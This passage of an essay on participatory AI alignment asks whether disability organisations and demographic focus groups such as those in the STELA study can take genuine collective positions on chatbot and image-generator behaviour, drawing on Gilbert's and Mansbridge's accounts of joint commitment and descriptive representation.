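By this test, most of the demographic groups in AI datasets are crowds. Women, millennials and White Americans, for example, have no procedure for adopting a group view of a chatbot's reply. Members of a narrower group, such as Black women under 30, may agree with one another more than women in general do, but they still have no way to adopt a joint position.

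According to Choksi and colleagues, the board of the US dwarfism organisation decides major questions by majority vote, including whether to take part in a large outside project. The Kenyan vision-impairment organisation records its decisions in writing and has a handbook of guidelines. These structures allow the organisations to take positions, but not on behalf of everyone with the same disability. A person with dwarfism who never joined has not authorised the board to speak for them, and a rival organisation could adopt the opposite view.

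Gilbert's account requires less procedure, since two friends can make a joint commitment without any rules. It might cover the 50 or so people who helped to negotiate the Kenyan priorities, but it would be hard to extend to a blind shopkeeper who has never heard of the workshops.

### Focus groups without an organisation

Members of a demographic group can discuss AI without belonging to an organisation. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) recruited 44 people in the United States for eight online focus groups, two each for female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants.

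Experts on hate speech suggested themes, and a language model wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers selected six to ten conversations per session, avoiding any that seemed obviously harmless or very toxic. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were on a seven-point scale, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and then privately rated each one again.

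Participants gave reasons in the discussions that a score would have left out. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that after five years in industry the engineer was "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said that the chatbot should have stated that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that such an answer might discourage someone from pursuing higher education at all.

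Two of the researchers turned comments like these into 38 rules for chatbots, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said. The team then sorted the rules by theme and compared them with rules that developers had written for three models. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the classifications in the *STELA* set, 4% in the set for DeepMind's Sparrow, and none in the sets for Claude and Llama 2. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% in the *STELA* set and 30% to 73% in the developers' sets.

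The rules are a good record of what some members care about, but they aren't a group's position on either kind of account. Nobody counted how many participants accepted each rule, and a rule went into the set even if only one of the two researchers had identified it. The participants also didn't adopt the rules together.

Comparisons between the four communities are especially fragile. Impartiality made up 24% of the Latino classifications and 15% of the African American ones, but the counts were only five rules and four.

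*STELA*'s participants also had less control over the agenda than the disability organisations, which chose their own themes from the start. *CALMA* (2025), which proposes another way to find out what communities want from AI, describes *STELA*'s participants as evaluating dialogues that researchers had selected to fit predefined themes. That is mostly fair, although Bergman and colleagues asked the first focus group from each community what was missing and used the answers to choose conversations for the second.

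### The costs of speaking together

Discussion can reveal considerations that people would have missed on their own, but it can also make them hide their disagreement. Private ratings before and after a discussion offer some protection against this, and they let researchers see how much people changed their ratings. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, participants annotated individually before they discussed their differences in focus groups.

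The paper on Community Scorers includes no private ratings from members before or after the workshops, so readers cannot tell how much disagreement the negotiations resolved and how much they silenced. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) instead studied disability in AI images by holding eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. Unlike a single lead's score, a study like this can report several views side by side.

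Choksi and colleagues report that the lead of one organisation said it usually used large WhatsApp groups to ask members to consent to sharing their data. Choksi and colleagues see this as a sign of trust and openness, and it may be. But it could also make dissent harder, because anyone who wants to refuse has to do so in front of the leaders and everyone else in the group.

Leaders may also have priorities of their own. The US organisation's lead said that its direction changed with whoever was elected, that members from long-established families had extra influence, and that places on the conference committee depended on "who knows who". When its leaders expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly or filed complaints, and a few said they no longer wanted to belong. The organisation put some people on probation and stopped selling one company's products because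 of the company's behaviour. The statement may well have been the organisation's position, but not all members shared it.

All three organisations were also paid for their months of work on the image project. They were right to expect this, but an organisation contracted to deliver a dataset may find it harder to conclude that its members don't agree on what the dataset should contain.

People outside the organisation have even less influence. Suppose a fifth of the people with a disability belong to an organisation, and 80% of its members but 40% of non-members like a certain kind of portrayal. Overall support is then 48%, so the organisation could accurately report 80% support among its members for a portrayal that most people with the disability do not like.

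### When shared identity makes a good representative

Of the three project leads whom Choksi and colleagues interviewed, two belonged to the disability community they represented. Whether this matters depends on what the representative has to do. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, examines descriptive representation, in which representatives share the typical experiences or visible characteristics of the people they represent. She defends it in four contexts:

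- The group mistrusts outsiders, so its members communicate better with one of their own.
- The group's interests are not yet fully articulated, so a representative needs to recognise them from experience.
- People have historically doubted that members of the group are able to rule.
- Past discrimination has made the political system seem less legitimate to the group.

The first two contexts fit the disability organisations well. The Kenyan vision-impairment lead recalled that people had turned pictures of disabled people into memes, and that a contractor had once contacted families without going through the organisation. Few communities have settled views on how an image generator should portray them, so a blind lead might think of a problem that no researcher had listed.

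Mansbridge argues that shared experience matters far more for deliberation than for aggregation. This supports having disabled people run the workshops and choose the photographs. It gives less support to letting one of them supply all the ratings, since by then the lead is no longer discussing anything with the members. She also thinks deliberation should ideally include a representative of every group that might contribute a new perspective. A blind lead may know little about living with low vision, and a lead from a city may not know what a rural school is like.

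Mansbridge also accepts that sharing an identity does not guarantee good representation. In the 1970s, most women in New Hampshire's legislature did not see themselves as acting for women. Her main test is how well representatives serve people's substantive interests, so a lead without the disability could in principle do better than one who has it. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), she adds that the best descriptive representative varies with the context. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, an introduction to later essays on her argument, warns against essentialising women, or treating them as if they all shared one nature. A developer who assumed that any blind person could speak for blind people would make the same mistake.

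A lead backed by the organisation has a better claim than that, but the claim can expire. Members of the US organisation can elect a new board, which may change the organisation's priorities. A scorer trained on the old lead's ratings would keep applying the old priorities until someone collected new ratings, and the paper describes no way for members to demand them.
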